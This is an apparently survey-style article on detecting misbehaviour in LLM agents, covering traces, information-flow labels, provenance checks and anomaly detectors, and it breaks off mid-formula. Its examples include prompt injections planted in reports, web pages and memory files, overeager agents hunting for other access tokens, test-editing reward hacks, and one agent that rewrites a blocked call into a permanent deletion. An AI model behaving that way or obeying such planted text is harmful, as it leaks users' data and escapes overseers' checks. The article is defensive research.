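# Detecting misbehaviour in deployed LLM agents

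## What agents record and what a detector can see

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task over several steps, calling tools to read files, run commands, search the web and send messages. Companies let agents act with less and less supervision, and agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, such as deleting a colleague's work or sending private data to a stranger. Each run can leave a record, and detecting misbehaviour means finding the bad actions in that record, either in time to stop them or afterwards.

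Automatic checks are useful largely because people tire of checking every action themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

### One run as a trace

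Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the sales report in a certain folder and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. The agent calls a tool named read_file with the report's path, and the tool returns the text. The agent then calls send_email with Priya's address and the summary, and the mail server returns a confirmation.

Each of these actions is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, the arguments the agent supplied and the result. The trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the recorded sequence of the request, the tool calls and their results. Papers differ on what a trace includes. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a system for blocking suspicious calls, writes a trace as τ = (u, c₁, …, cₙ), where u is the user's prompt and cᵢ is the i-th tool call. This definition omits the agent's final reply because the system intercepts only calls. *From Agent Traces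 to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes far more in the trace, such as retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents. It also distinguishes the trace from provenance, the record of where a value or decision came from and through which steps. In the example, the trace shows a file read and then an email, while the provenance would connect the sentences of the email to the report, and Priya's address to the user's request.

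A bad run can use the same tools in the same order as a normal one. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) illustrates data theft with an agent that reads sensitive data with read_file and sends it out with send_email. Suppose somebody has planted an instruction in a sales report to email the full text to an outside address. If the agent obeys, only the recipient and body of the email differ from those in a normal run.

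A detector is any method that scores or flags an action or a trace as misbehaviour. Examples include a rule that rejects unknown email addresses and a statistical classifier trained on past runs. A monitor is a detector that uses a language model to read the trace.

### Kinds of misbehaviour

The planted line is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions in content the agent reads that are meant to redirect it. If they succeed, the run is hijacked. The email could also go wrong without an attacker. The agent might find two reports in the folder and send Priya the confidential one through an honest misreading of the request. Or the mail tool might reject the login, and the agent might then search the disk for another password and use it. Anthropic calls this kind of unauthorised action, taken on the agent's own initiative, overeager behaviour. Its internal log includes a similar real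 case, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

In reward hacking, an agent passes a task's test or scores well on it without doing what the user wanted. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program might edit the failing tests until they pass. An agent can do this without leaking anything or accessing anything off limits.

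Papers often use one word for several of these. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) call an action aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not somebody else's, causes no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. They call any other action a "misaligned action". An inefficient or unsuccessful step can therefore be aligned, but a hijack, a harmful slip and a pointless detour into an unrelated application are all misaligned. Anthropic reserves "a misaligned model" for an agent that pursues a goal of its own. When it described auto mode, it reported that it had not seen this in practice. A detector of "misalignment" may therefore be designed to find clumsy mistakes or a model working against its user.

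Ning and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,264 steps taken by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The monitor they built caught 89.9% of the steps that followed malicious instructions, 73.8% of the harmful mistakes and 67.7% of the irrelevant actions. They attribute the gap to explicit cues that come with injected instructions and that mistakes may lack. The monitor was also poor at identifying the kind of bad step it had caught. When it labelled one a harmful mistake, it was right about 41% of the time. Because spontaneous mistakes are rare, the researchers inserted extra ones into normal runs, which probably inflated the monitor's results slightly. Among the misaligned steps that arose without an attacker, it caught 72.5% in the runs with insertions and 66.5% in the others.

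A detector's design can also exclude a whole kind of misbehaviour. Zavrak's threat model consists of an adversary who tampers with the arguments or results of tool calls, so a detector based on it is not meant to flag an agent that exceeds its authority unprompted. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. In the design it first described, edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control. This is reasonable if the worry is a destructive command, but the classifier would never check an agent's edits to the project's own tests, the reward hack described above.

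### Four levels of observation

What a detector can catch depends further on how much of the run it receives. The levels below go from least to most.

| Level | In the example run | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and lengths | read_file, then send_email; the size of each result | The company deploying the agent; an outside auditor, if the company shares its logs |
| Arguments and results | The file path, the report's text, the recipient, the body of the email | The deploying company, if it records them; the model's developer, when it hosts the model; an auditor by agreement |
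| Written reasoning | The model's notes on which file to open and whom to write to | The developer in full; its customers as a summary or not at all |
| Model internals | Activations and attention weights while the model composes the email | The developer, or whoever runs a model with published weights |

Many companies may have less data than they think. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends logging the name of each tool, but makes arguments and results opt-in and warns that they may contain sensitive information. Storage costs and privacy rules are among the reasons. A company that installs standard logging with its default settings could therefore have only the first level.

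Zavrak used a public collection of agent sessions to measure how much worse detection gets without the text of tool arguments and results. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad run above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given tool names, result lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached 0.640, with wide variation between repetitions. The same type of classifier reached 0.917 when given the text of the arguments and results. The attacks in this collection mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs, not which tools the agent called, as in the email example. An attack that made the agent call a tool it never normally uses should be easier to detect from tool names alone.

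Even a complete record of arguments and results omits the work that happens inside the model. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents school mathematics problems and a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted answers, then checked whether the agents noticed. Across eight models, the most common discrepancy was a silent override, in which the model replaced the wrong value without calling the calculator again. This stopped the error from spreading, but a detector that looked for a second call recorded no check. If used to find careless agents, that detector would have wrongly flagged some that had caught the error.

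A detector need not use all the data it can access. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier because hostile text can enter through them, and withholds the agent's own prose because it might sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Restoring both lowered the classifier's performance on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. Without them, however, the classifier cannot always tell where information came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up.

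Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Customers of the large developers do not see the original text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its API documentation, states that customers receive a summary written by a second model or, by default on newer models, an empty field. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries on request. The exception is open-weight models. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its full reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains what to do with it. For closed models, then, only the developer can in practice use methods that need the original reasoning. Wang and colleagues caution that even the original reasoning is model output rather than a direct observation of the computation behind the action, and a model can cite a passage that it did not use.

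Model internals are the numbers inside the model as it runs. Outside auditors seldom see them, and have little access in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best third-party assessments lack independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that evaluators need access to internals because a model may recognise a test without writing so in its chain of thought. Apollo has a stake in the answer, and its argument concerns testing more than the surveillance of deployed agents, but auditors of deployed agents face the same problem. Auditors who work from a company's traces also have to trust that the company hasn't altered them. Wang and colleagues compared published descriptions of logging systems and found no mention of signatures or other protection against later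 changes.

### Before the action or after the run

A check before execution examines the proposed send_email call, including its recipient and body, and can still stop it. It has to assess the call without seeing the consequences, and Ning and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the task. *Agent-Sentry* and Anthropic's classifier also run at this point. Such checks have become common, and Anthropic has turned its classifier on by default for several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, August 2026).

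An audit works on the finished trace. Zavrak's detector is an audit because it builds a graph of all the calls in a session before it classifies anything. Zavrak recommends it for compliance and incident investigation, not for blocking. It flags the example run only after the agent has sent the email. An audit can take longer, though, and can use evidence that did not exist when the agent acted, such as a second email to the same stranger. A method's score on finished traces therefore doesn't show how well it would do halfway through a run, when the step that reveals the misbehaviour may not have happened yet. In the example run, that step is the attempt to email out the sales report, since reading the report is innocent on its own.

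### What a method needs

Zavrak compares earlier detectors by whether they need labelled scenarios, model internals or inference calls at detection time, which is a convenient way to classify any method. Labelled scenarios are tasks with example runs already marked normal or faulty. TraceAegis needs them because it checks each new run against templates derived from labelled runs of the same scenario. MindGuard needs model internals because it uses the agent's attention weights to work out what influenced a decision. SentinelAgent needs inference calls because it runs a language model for each check, which adds expense and delay. TrajAD needs both labels and an inference call. Trajectory Guard, a set of fixed rules, needs none of the three, but by Zavrak's account it cannot generalise beyond the patterns written into it.

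The list omits access to arguments and results, which Zavrak's own detector needs. The detector does not use internals or inference calls to a large model. Zavrak concedes that where privacy rules forbid reading arguments and results, the version with an AUROC of about 0.64 may be the only one available. The supervised form of the detector, which gave its best results, also needs labels.

### How to read the scores

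Recall is the share of misbehaving runs that a detector flags. Some sources, including Anthropic, instead report the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable runs that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that misbehaved, and prevalence is the share of all runs that misbehave. All of these terms also apply to single actions.

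Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the alarm threshold the user sets, while AUROC averages over every possible threshold. In Zavrak's experiment, the AUROC was 0.917, and the chosen threshold gave a recall of 76.9% and a false-positive rate of 10.7%.

Ning and colleagues tested their monitor on 1,000 misaligned and 1,264 aligned steps, so 44% of the steps were misaligned. In its strongest configuration, the monitor had a recall of 76.8% and a precision of 89.9%. It therefore flagged 768 of the misaligned steps and raised about 86 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 7%. In Zavrak's main collection, an even higher share of sessions, 86%, contain attacks. Misbehaviour is far rarer in deployed agents, so the same recall and false-positive rate would yield a much lower precision there.

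## Tracing an action back to its source

In the example run, Priya's address comes from the user's request, while in the hijacked version the outside address comes from a line in the sales report. Several detectors rely on this difference in source.

The case for this approach is that an agent works on somebody's behalf, so the goal and important details of any legitimate action, such as whom to pay or which file to delete, must come from the user or a source the user trusts. If they don't, the agent either made them up or took them from someone with no authority to give them. Either way the action is suspect, and the detector does not have to work out what the model intended. One test can therefore cover attacks, misreadings and inventions. It should also work against unfamiliar attacks, because it does not depend on recognising malicious wording. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and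 Sands, 2026) describes the search for such wording as an arms race in which every detector prompts a new evasion.

An action alone often provides too little information to judge it. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have induced it, and the system log can look the same in both cases.

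An action's "source" can mean what influenced it or what supports it, a distinction Wang and colleagues draw. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. A detector that tracks influence flags a tool call when untrusted data helped produce it, while one that looks for support flags a call when nothing in the record justifies it, so the two can disagree about the same call.

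### Labels and fixed rules

Influence tracking borrows from information-flow control, a computer security technique that dates from the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label with two parts. The first, integrity, records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The second, confidentiality, records how secret the data is. It can be marked simply as public or secret, but a list of the people allowed to read the data is more useful.

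When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. This operation is called a join and written ⊔. For trust, T ⊔ U = U, so anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For secrecy, the join keeps only the readers allowed by both labels. If Priya and Tom may read one file and only Tom may read another, a summary of both may go only to Tom.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic rules for tool calls:

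- **Trust.** Let ℓ₀ be the label on the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the labels on its arguments. A call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the trust part of ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is T.
- **Secrecy.** Let R be the people who would receive the data and S the people allowed to read it. The call may go ahead only if R ⊆ S.

Suppose the company in the example treats its shared folder as untrusted, because many people can edit the files, and allows only staff to read the sales report. The user's request starts out trusted. The agent then calls read_file, which adds the report's text to the model's context, meaning everything the model takes into account when it writes its next output. Nobody can trace exactly which parts of the context shaped that output, so the system assumes that all of them did. From then on, every call the model writes has the label U.

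If the planted line makes the agent write to an outside address, both rules block the email. The trust rule blocks it because the call depends on untrusted text, and the secrecy rule blocks it because the recipient is not on the list of readers. But if the report has no planted line and the agent writes to Priya as asked, the trust rule still blocks the email, although the secrecy rule alone would allow it.

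### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 apply such rules while stopping somewhat less legitimate work. Both are built to block calls, but their rules also act as detectors, and each legitimate call they block is a false alarm.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the run. When read_file returns the report, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. To get a summary, the planning model passes the variable to a second model that has no tools, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable. The planning model then calls send_email with Priya as the recipient and the second variable as the body. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both come from a trusted context. Only the body is untrusted, and the company can write a policy that allows untrusted text there.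 The planted line still reaches the second model and can spoil the summary, but it cannot change who receives the email.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the answer, since a single bit can hardly carry an instruction. The published evaluation did not use this feature.

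Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough alone. Stopping every attack also depended on favourable labels. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of its attacks used. A company has to choose its labels without knowing the attacks in advance.

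The rules also considerably reduced the number of tasks completed. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 75% of the workspace tasks and 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES with its rules on completed 59% and 52.5%. The ordinary agent under the same kind of rules completed only about 37% in each, so the variables did help. Many of the lost banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. A trust rule can't distinguish an agent that obeys a file because the user told it to from one that has been hijacked. Other tasks failed because the model handled variables poorly, and a stronger model reduced these failures. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

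CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) goes further in separating the plan from the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, again without tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary Python checks these records and allows or denies the call.

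An example plan for CaMeL reads the messages in a channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him a message. A hostile message in the channel cannot add a step to this plan, but it could trick the model that extracts the address into returning the attacker's instead. The interpreter records that the address came from the channel, so a policy can block its use as a recipient. The policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the channel. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completes.

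The tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the account balance is low. For a wealthy customer the change never happens, so CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, acknowledges that it has the same gap because it uses the same interpreter. FIDES does not try to track such indirect flows. Costa and colleagues judged that a rule strict enough to stop them would forbid too many calls.

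Other systems try to reduce the loss of useful work. RTBAS, as *PACE* (2026) describes it, asks the user to confirm a call when automated screening cannot decide. This brings back the approval prompts that Claude Code's users stopped reading. *APPA* (2026) instead offers the agent permitted ways to continue after a block. It recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, and task completion ranged from 64.2% to 91%. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose label tracking comes with a computer-checked proof. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The amount of useful work lost therefore seems to depend on the system's design as well as on the use of labels.

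### AGATE and the problem of copied text

A company that wants to use FIDES or CaMeL has to build its agent around them, whereas *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) attaches to existing agents. It connects to the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues wrote adapters for DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw. AGATE uses fixed rules to make its decisions, with no inference calls.

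AGATE's authority check accepts permission only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness itself reports, so a statement in a document that the user approved something has no effect. An approval applies to one exact set of arguments and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. In one test, a memory file falsely stated that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools approved in advance, AGATE denied the refund call. If the operator had broadly allowed the refund tool, the call would have passed the authority check, leaving only the check on data.

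For that second check, AGATE cuts the text an agent reads into overlapping 12-character pieces and stores a fingerprint of each. It then looks for the same pieces in the arguments of outgoing calls. Zhang and colleagues give the example of maintenance instructions that tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a publicly readable DNS record. The value is really the server's password-like credential. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but a match between the file and the record would reveal the leak.

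AGATE's logging component stores each event and builds a graph showing which inputs, actions and outputs belong together. In a replay test, the researchers ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two harnesses, 252 runs in all, and rebuilt the graphs from the stored events. The rebuilt graphs matched the ones built during the runs in all 63 scenarios on both harnesses, so an investigator can reliably reconstruct the graph from the log. This is the cleanest result in the published evaluation, which gives no overall recall. The test does not measure whether AGATE catches attacks or whether the log is complete. In the scenarios with a known list of expected stages, the logs contained 334 of 376 stages on one harness and 328 on the other.

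AGATE's denials in harmless runs are more informative about its use as a detector. It denied at least one call in six of eleven benign file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five hit text that the task legitimately reused, two came from false matches on file names, and one was correct under the configured rule. A denial does not necessarily make the task fail, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks failed. Still, file processing consists mostly of moving text from one file to another, and a text match cannot distinguish this from theft unless the operator also specifies which destinations are acceptable.

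Exact matching can also miss a call it should stop. In a mailbox-cleaning test, AGATE denied a call because of the data it contained. The agent then rewrote the arguments and called a simulated tool for permanent deletion, and this call went through.

### When the wording changes

Rewriting is a general problem for literal tracking because language models constantly paraphrase, summarise and translate. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to put a confidential patient note into its memo in polished language. The memo then gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's wording, so a text match finds nothing. A rule that flags any report written after reading a web page would catch this case, but it would also flag every ordinary research run.

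The NeuroTaint system audits finished traces by checking for progressively looser connections between a source and a tool call. It first checks for an exact marker that it inserted into the source, then for shared stretches of text. Next it compares meanings, using numerical representations of the texts, and repeats this comparison on smaller chunks so that one bad paragraph is not missed in a long page. If none of these checks finds a connection, it gives a language model the run with the suspicious source replaced by neutral text and has it predict whether the agent would still have made the call. This last check is for sources that changed the agent's decision without leaving any words in the call's arguments, such as a planted "policy" that makes the agent forward ordinary emails to an attacker. The prediction is weaker evidence than an actual rerun.

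Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint had a recall of 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 8%. A baseline modelled on FIDES had a recall of 54% and a false-positive rate of 53%, which is no better than guessing. In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, it had to match content by meaning, often after repeated paraphrasing.

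The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers who built NeuroTaint also designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow it targets, whereas FIDES is designed to block risky calls, not to establish whether a particular text got through. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the twenty agent frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that it failed to recognise their tools. Both systems had a recall of over 98% on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that labels runs simply as unsafe.

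*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) combines direct text comparison with judgements by a language model. A planning model that receives only the user's request and the list of tools specifies in advance where each sensitive argument must come from. If an argument should be a literal copy, the system first compares the text directly. If it requires interpretation, a language model judges whether it follows from the specified source.

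### ProvenanceGuard's three conditions

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which checks whether each tool call an agent proposes is supported before the agent carries it out. It is designed for agents that misunderstand the user or make unjustified assumptions, and does not address deliberate attacks. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent proposes a call to money_transfer, which would pay Daniel instead.

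In their notation, q is the user's request, D is the documentation of the available tools, and h is the history of earlier calls and results. The proposed call consists of a tool t and a set of arguments a, each pairing a parameter p with a value v. A subtask s is a piece of work that a single call can do. The tool condition is:

ToolProven(t, q, D) ⇔ ∃ d ∈ D, s : SpecifiedBy(t, d) ∧ ContributeTo(s, q) ∧ RelevantTo(d, s)

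The tool's documentation must show that the tool suits a subtask that would help fulfil the request. The money_transfer tool suits the subtask "transfer money to Daniel", but that subtask does not help fulfil a request to ask Daniel for money, so the call fails this requirement.

The parameter condition applies once the tool is right:

ParamProven(a, d, s, q, h) ⇔ CanAddress(d, a, s) ∧ ∀ (p, v) ∈ a, ∃ e ∈ E(q, h) : DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

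Here E(q, h) is the set of facts found in the request and the history. Together, the arguments must be able to accomplish the subtask, and each value must follow from at least one of these facts. If the agent chose the correct tool but asked Daniel for $300, the call would fail this check, because the request supports $30 and nothing supports $300. A value can be inferred from the facts without appearing word for word. For example, a payment of $1,700 has a source if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month.

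A call can meet both conditions and still rest on a guess. The interpretation condition is:

InterpProven(t, a, q, D, h, s) ⇔ ¬∃ (t′, a′) ≢ (t, a) : Admissible(t′, a′, q, D, h, s)

An alternative call (t′, a′) is admissible if it satisfies the tool and parameter conditions for the same subtask. The proposed call passes only if no different call is equally well supported. Suppose the user has two contacts named Daniel and nothing indicates which one owes the money. A request to either would be admissible, so the agent should ask. Another example from the research literature is a user who tells the agent to "handle" a payment request. Paying and declining both fit that instruction, so an agent that pays without asking has made the user's decision for them.

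The working system turns these conditions into a series of checks and stops at the first failure:

1. It lets through tools that only read information, relying on labels supplied by the tools' developers.
2. It takes the subtask from the agent's own plan and has a language model judge whether the tool suits it.
3. A language model picks out the arguments that ought to have a source, such as a recipient or an amount, and looks for evidence for each.
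4. A language model checks whether the context supports more than one action. It does not get to see the proposed call, so that it cannot simply find reasons for it.

ProvenanceGuard needs an average of 3.6 inference calls per case, which add cost and delay, whereas AGATE needs none. But ProvenanceGuard can recognise that $1,700 follows from two months' rent, which comparing text would miss.

### How well ProvenanceGuard works

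The researchers used two benchmarks. From Agent-SafetyBench, they took the cases in which agents tend to act without the necessary information. GPT-5 produced 188 traces for these cases, and two of the researchers labelled them independently. Removing six unsuitable traces left 148 misaligned and 34 aligned ones. The other benchmark, WorkBench, has 690 tasks with known correct actions and existing traces from GPT-4. From these, the researchers took 62 traces in which the agent changed something it should not have, and 326 in which it completed at least part of the task without making such a change.

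The checks were run with each of 11 backbone models, the models that do the judging, and every test was repeated five times. The backbones ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. For comparison, the same models judged each action with one plain prompt that defined misalignment and, separately, with a single prompt that included the provenance conditions. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

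| Measure | Traces | Plain prompt | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed misaligned traces, Agent-SafetyBench | 148 | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Missed misaligned traces, WorkBench | 62 | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Interventions on aligned traces, Agent-SafetyBench | 34 | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interventions on successful traces, WorkBench | 326 | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

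On Agent-SafetyBench, ProvenanceGuard improved on the plain prompt with all 11 backbones, and missed fewer than 5% of the misaligned traces with each. These cases are mostly requests that leave out something important, which the interpretation condition is meant to address. Much of the gain came from the conditions themselves, since adding them to a single prompt alone cut the misses by two thirds.

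On WorkBench, which contains a wider mix of errors, the improvement was smaller and was statistically significant for six of the 11 models. With two models, ProvenanceGuard missed more than the plain prompt did: misses rose from 2.3% to 7.4% with GPT-5 and from 13.1% to 19.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plain prompt caught so much with these models partly because it intervened so often. ProvenanceGuard cut interventions in successful traces from 45.2% to 13.2% with GPT-5 and from about 40% to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company could reasonably accept a few more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The weakest models still did poorly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 51% of the misaligned traces even with ProvenanceGuard.

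The evidence on false alarms is more limited. There were only 34 aligned traces, so each one changes the intervention rate by about three percentage points. ProvenanceGuard intervened more often than the plain prompt with eight of the 11 models, by eight points on average. None of these increases was statistically significant, but She and colleagues warn that the sample may be too small to reveal a real difference. The 326 successful WorkBench traces are a larger sample, but some of the requests may have been unclear, in which case an intervention would be justified even though the agent guessed correctly.

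The traces in both benchmarks are also short, averaging just over two steps. Finding the source of an argument is much easier in a history of two calls than in one of two hundred, so these results may not hold for long runs.

### What a source does not settle

ProvenanceGuard's conditions check whether a value has a source, but not whether the source is trustworthy. E(q, h) includes the results of earlier tool calls, so the attacker's address in the sales report would count as evidence for the recipient. FIDES's label rules would block that address, but they don't check whether a value has a source. If the model has read only the user's request, everything it writes inherits the trusted label, including an invented amount of $300, which ProvenanceGuard's parameter condition could catch. A detector meant to catch both the address and the amount would need to check that each value has a source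 and that the source is trustworthy.

Free-form text is harder to trace because it has no single source. The body of an email or a piece of code is supposed to be new, so ProvenanceGuard leaves such arguments out of its checks, and FIDES can allow an email with an untrusted body if the recipient is trusted. For an agent that mainly writes code, these exemptions cover most of what matters. For example, a coding agent that rewrites a failing test would use an appropriate tool on a real project file, and the misconduct would be in the text it writes.

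ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan without checking it against the user's request. The tool condition requires that the subtask contribute to that request, but the working system accepts the subtask from the plan and checks only whether the tool suits it. If the agent should request $30 but has written "transfer $30 to Daniel" in its plan, money_transfer suits the plan, and the recipient and amount both appear in the user's request. Going by the published description, the system might therefore miss the mistake in the paper's own example. The researchers acknowledge the general problem, but they decided against having the guard work out its own plan because this would add delay and the guard's plan could be wrong too. The benchmark traces did not include plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them afterwards and could see the proposed call while doing so. The tests therefore do not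 show how the system copes with the plans that agents actually write.

Rule-based methods also depend on labels that somebody has to assign. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect of this dependence on a detector that sorts tools into classes by keywords in their names. The sorting agreed with careful hand labels for 47 of 54 tools. Across four ways of assigning the classes, recall on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the false alarm rate on benign runs ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. The paper also reports that an attacker could plant false provenance information in the trace. The detector resisted this attack once it accepted provenance only from a trusted tool result, such as a reply from the company's account directory, and the change did not affect its recall or false alarms.

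These methods work without labelled scenarios or access to model internals, but someone has to describe every new tool and decide which of its outputs to trust. Agent-Sentry and TraceAegis reduce this work by learning from earlier runs which actions are normal.

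## Comparing a run with earlier normal runs

Suppose the agent that summarises sales reports has run hundreds of times over the past year, each time reading a file from the same folder and emailing a colleague. If one day it also deletes the file, or emails an address outside the company, that run looks suspicious even if nobody foresaw the attack or wrote a rule against it.

This reasoning depends on agents behaving fairly regularly. *Agent-Sentry* argues that most do, because companies deploy them for particular jobs and never need most of the combinations of actions that their tools allow. An email agent could forward a message and then delete it, but it would rarely have a reason to, whereas an attacker might do so to hide a theft. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, researchers condensed each of twelve public collections of agent runs into a finite-state machine, which is a set of states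 and the allowed steps between them. The machines needed only 7 to 43 states and could replay almost everything in runs not used to build them, with a fitness of at least 0.997 out of 1. However, the collections included failed runs, so the same small machine could represent both good and bad behaviour. Regularity therefore helps to limit false alarms but does not guarantee that misbehaviour will look unusual.

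Comparing whole runs can also reveal harm that is invisible in a single call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* cites STAC, a set of attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time by chaining calls that each look harmless.

### TraceAegis

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from an agent's past tool calls and their results, without needing the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of the two test agents works for a clinic. It looks up keywords for a patient's symptoms, uses a tool to find which departments to recommend, and fetches a checklist from each department.

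The order of these calls can vary. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may fetch the orthopaedic checklist before the psychiatric one or after it. TraceAegis therefore assigns each tool a level, based on how early it appears in normal runs, and adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs. Tools on the same level can appear in any order. TraceAegis then splits each run into units that follow the levels, so this patient's run becomes one path from symptoms to orthopaedics and another from symptoms to psychiatry.

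Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, stating what led to the action. It merges the rules for units with the same sequence of tools. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the merged rule accepts either.

TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit that no normal run contained. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the circumstances fit the rules. This second check is fairly lenient, because two sets of conditions match if an item in one has a similar meaning to an item in the other, and a missing value matches anything.

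Liu and colleagues' paper shows that TraceAegis builds its templates automatically from historical normal traces. Nobody has to write the templates, mark individual steps or supply examples of attacks. Zavrak describes the method as requiring "labeled per-scenario templates", but the only label it needs is "normal", for each run it learns from. Someone has to establish that those runs were normal, and do so again for each agent, because rules learned from a clinic's agent are useless for a purchasing agent. In the tests, the researchers ensured that the runs were normal by giving the agents valid requests and making sure the tools responded as expected. A company that learns from live logs would have to check the runs itself.

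The second test agent submits purchase requests to the right division of a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs used tools in a new sequence, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain. In the clinic test, TraceAegis did best with DeepSeek-V3, with 96.3% recall and 96.7% precision. Without the learned rules, the same model had 77.7% recall and 94.0% precision. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis did best with GPT-OSS-120B. The rules raised that model's recall from 49.0% to 93.3%, while its precision stayed at about 95%.

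Splitting the runs into units contributed much of this. When the researchers removed that step in the clinic test, precision with DeepSeek-V3 fell to 65.0%, and the language model wrote muddled rules that mixed visits to several departments.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. A planted configuration file made the agent depart from its normal workflow, for example by writing its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such departures. Liu and colleagues do not report how many normal runs it flagged in this test, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

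### Praetor

TraceAegis examines finished runs, whereas Praetor, presented in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026), blocks unfamiliar calls before they happen. Praetor adapts an idea from Forrest and colleagues, who showed in 1996 that short sequences of requests to the operating system characterise a Unix program's normal behaviour, and that departures from them can indicate a break-in.

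Praetor compiles normal runs into an automaton. Its state after the j-th call is

sⱼ = (tⱼ, (tⱼ₋₃, tⱼ₋₂, tⱼ₋₁)),

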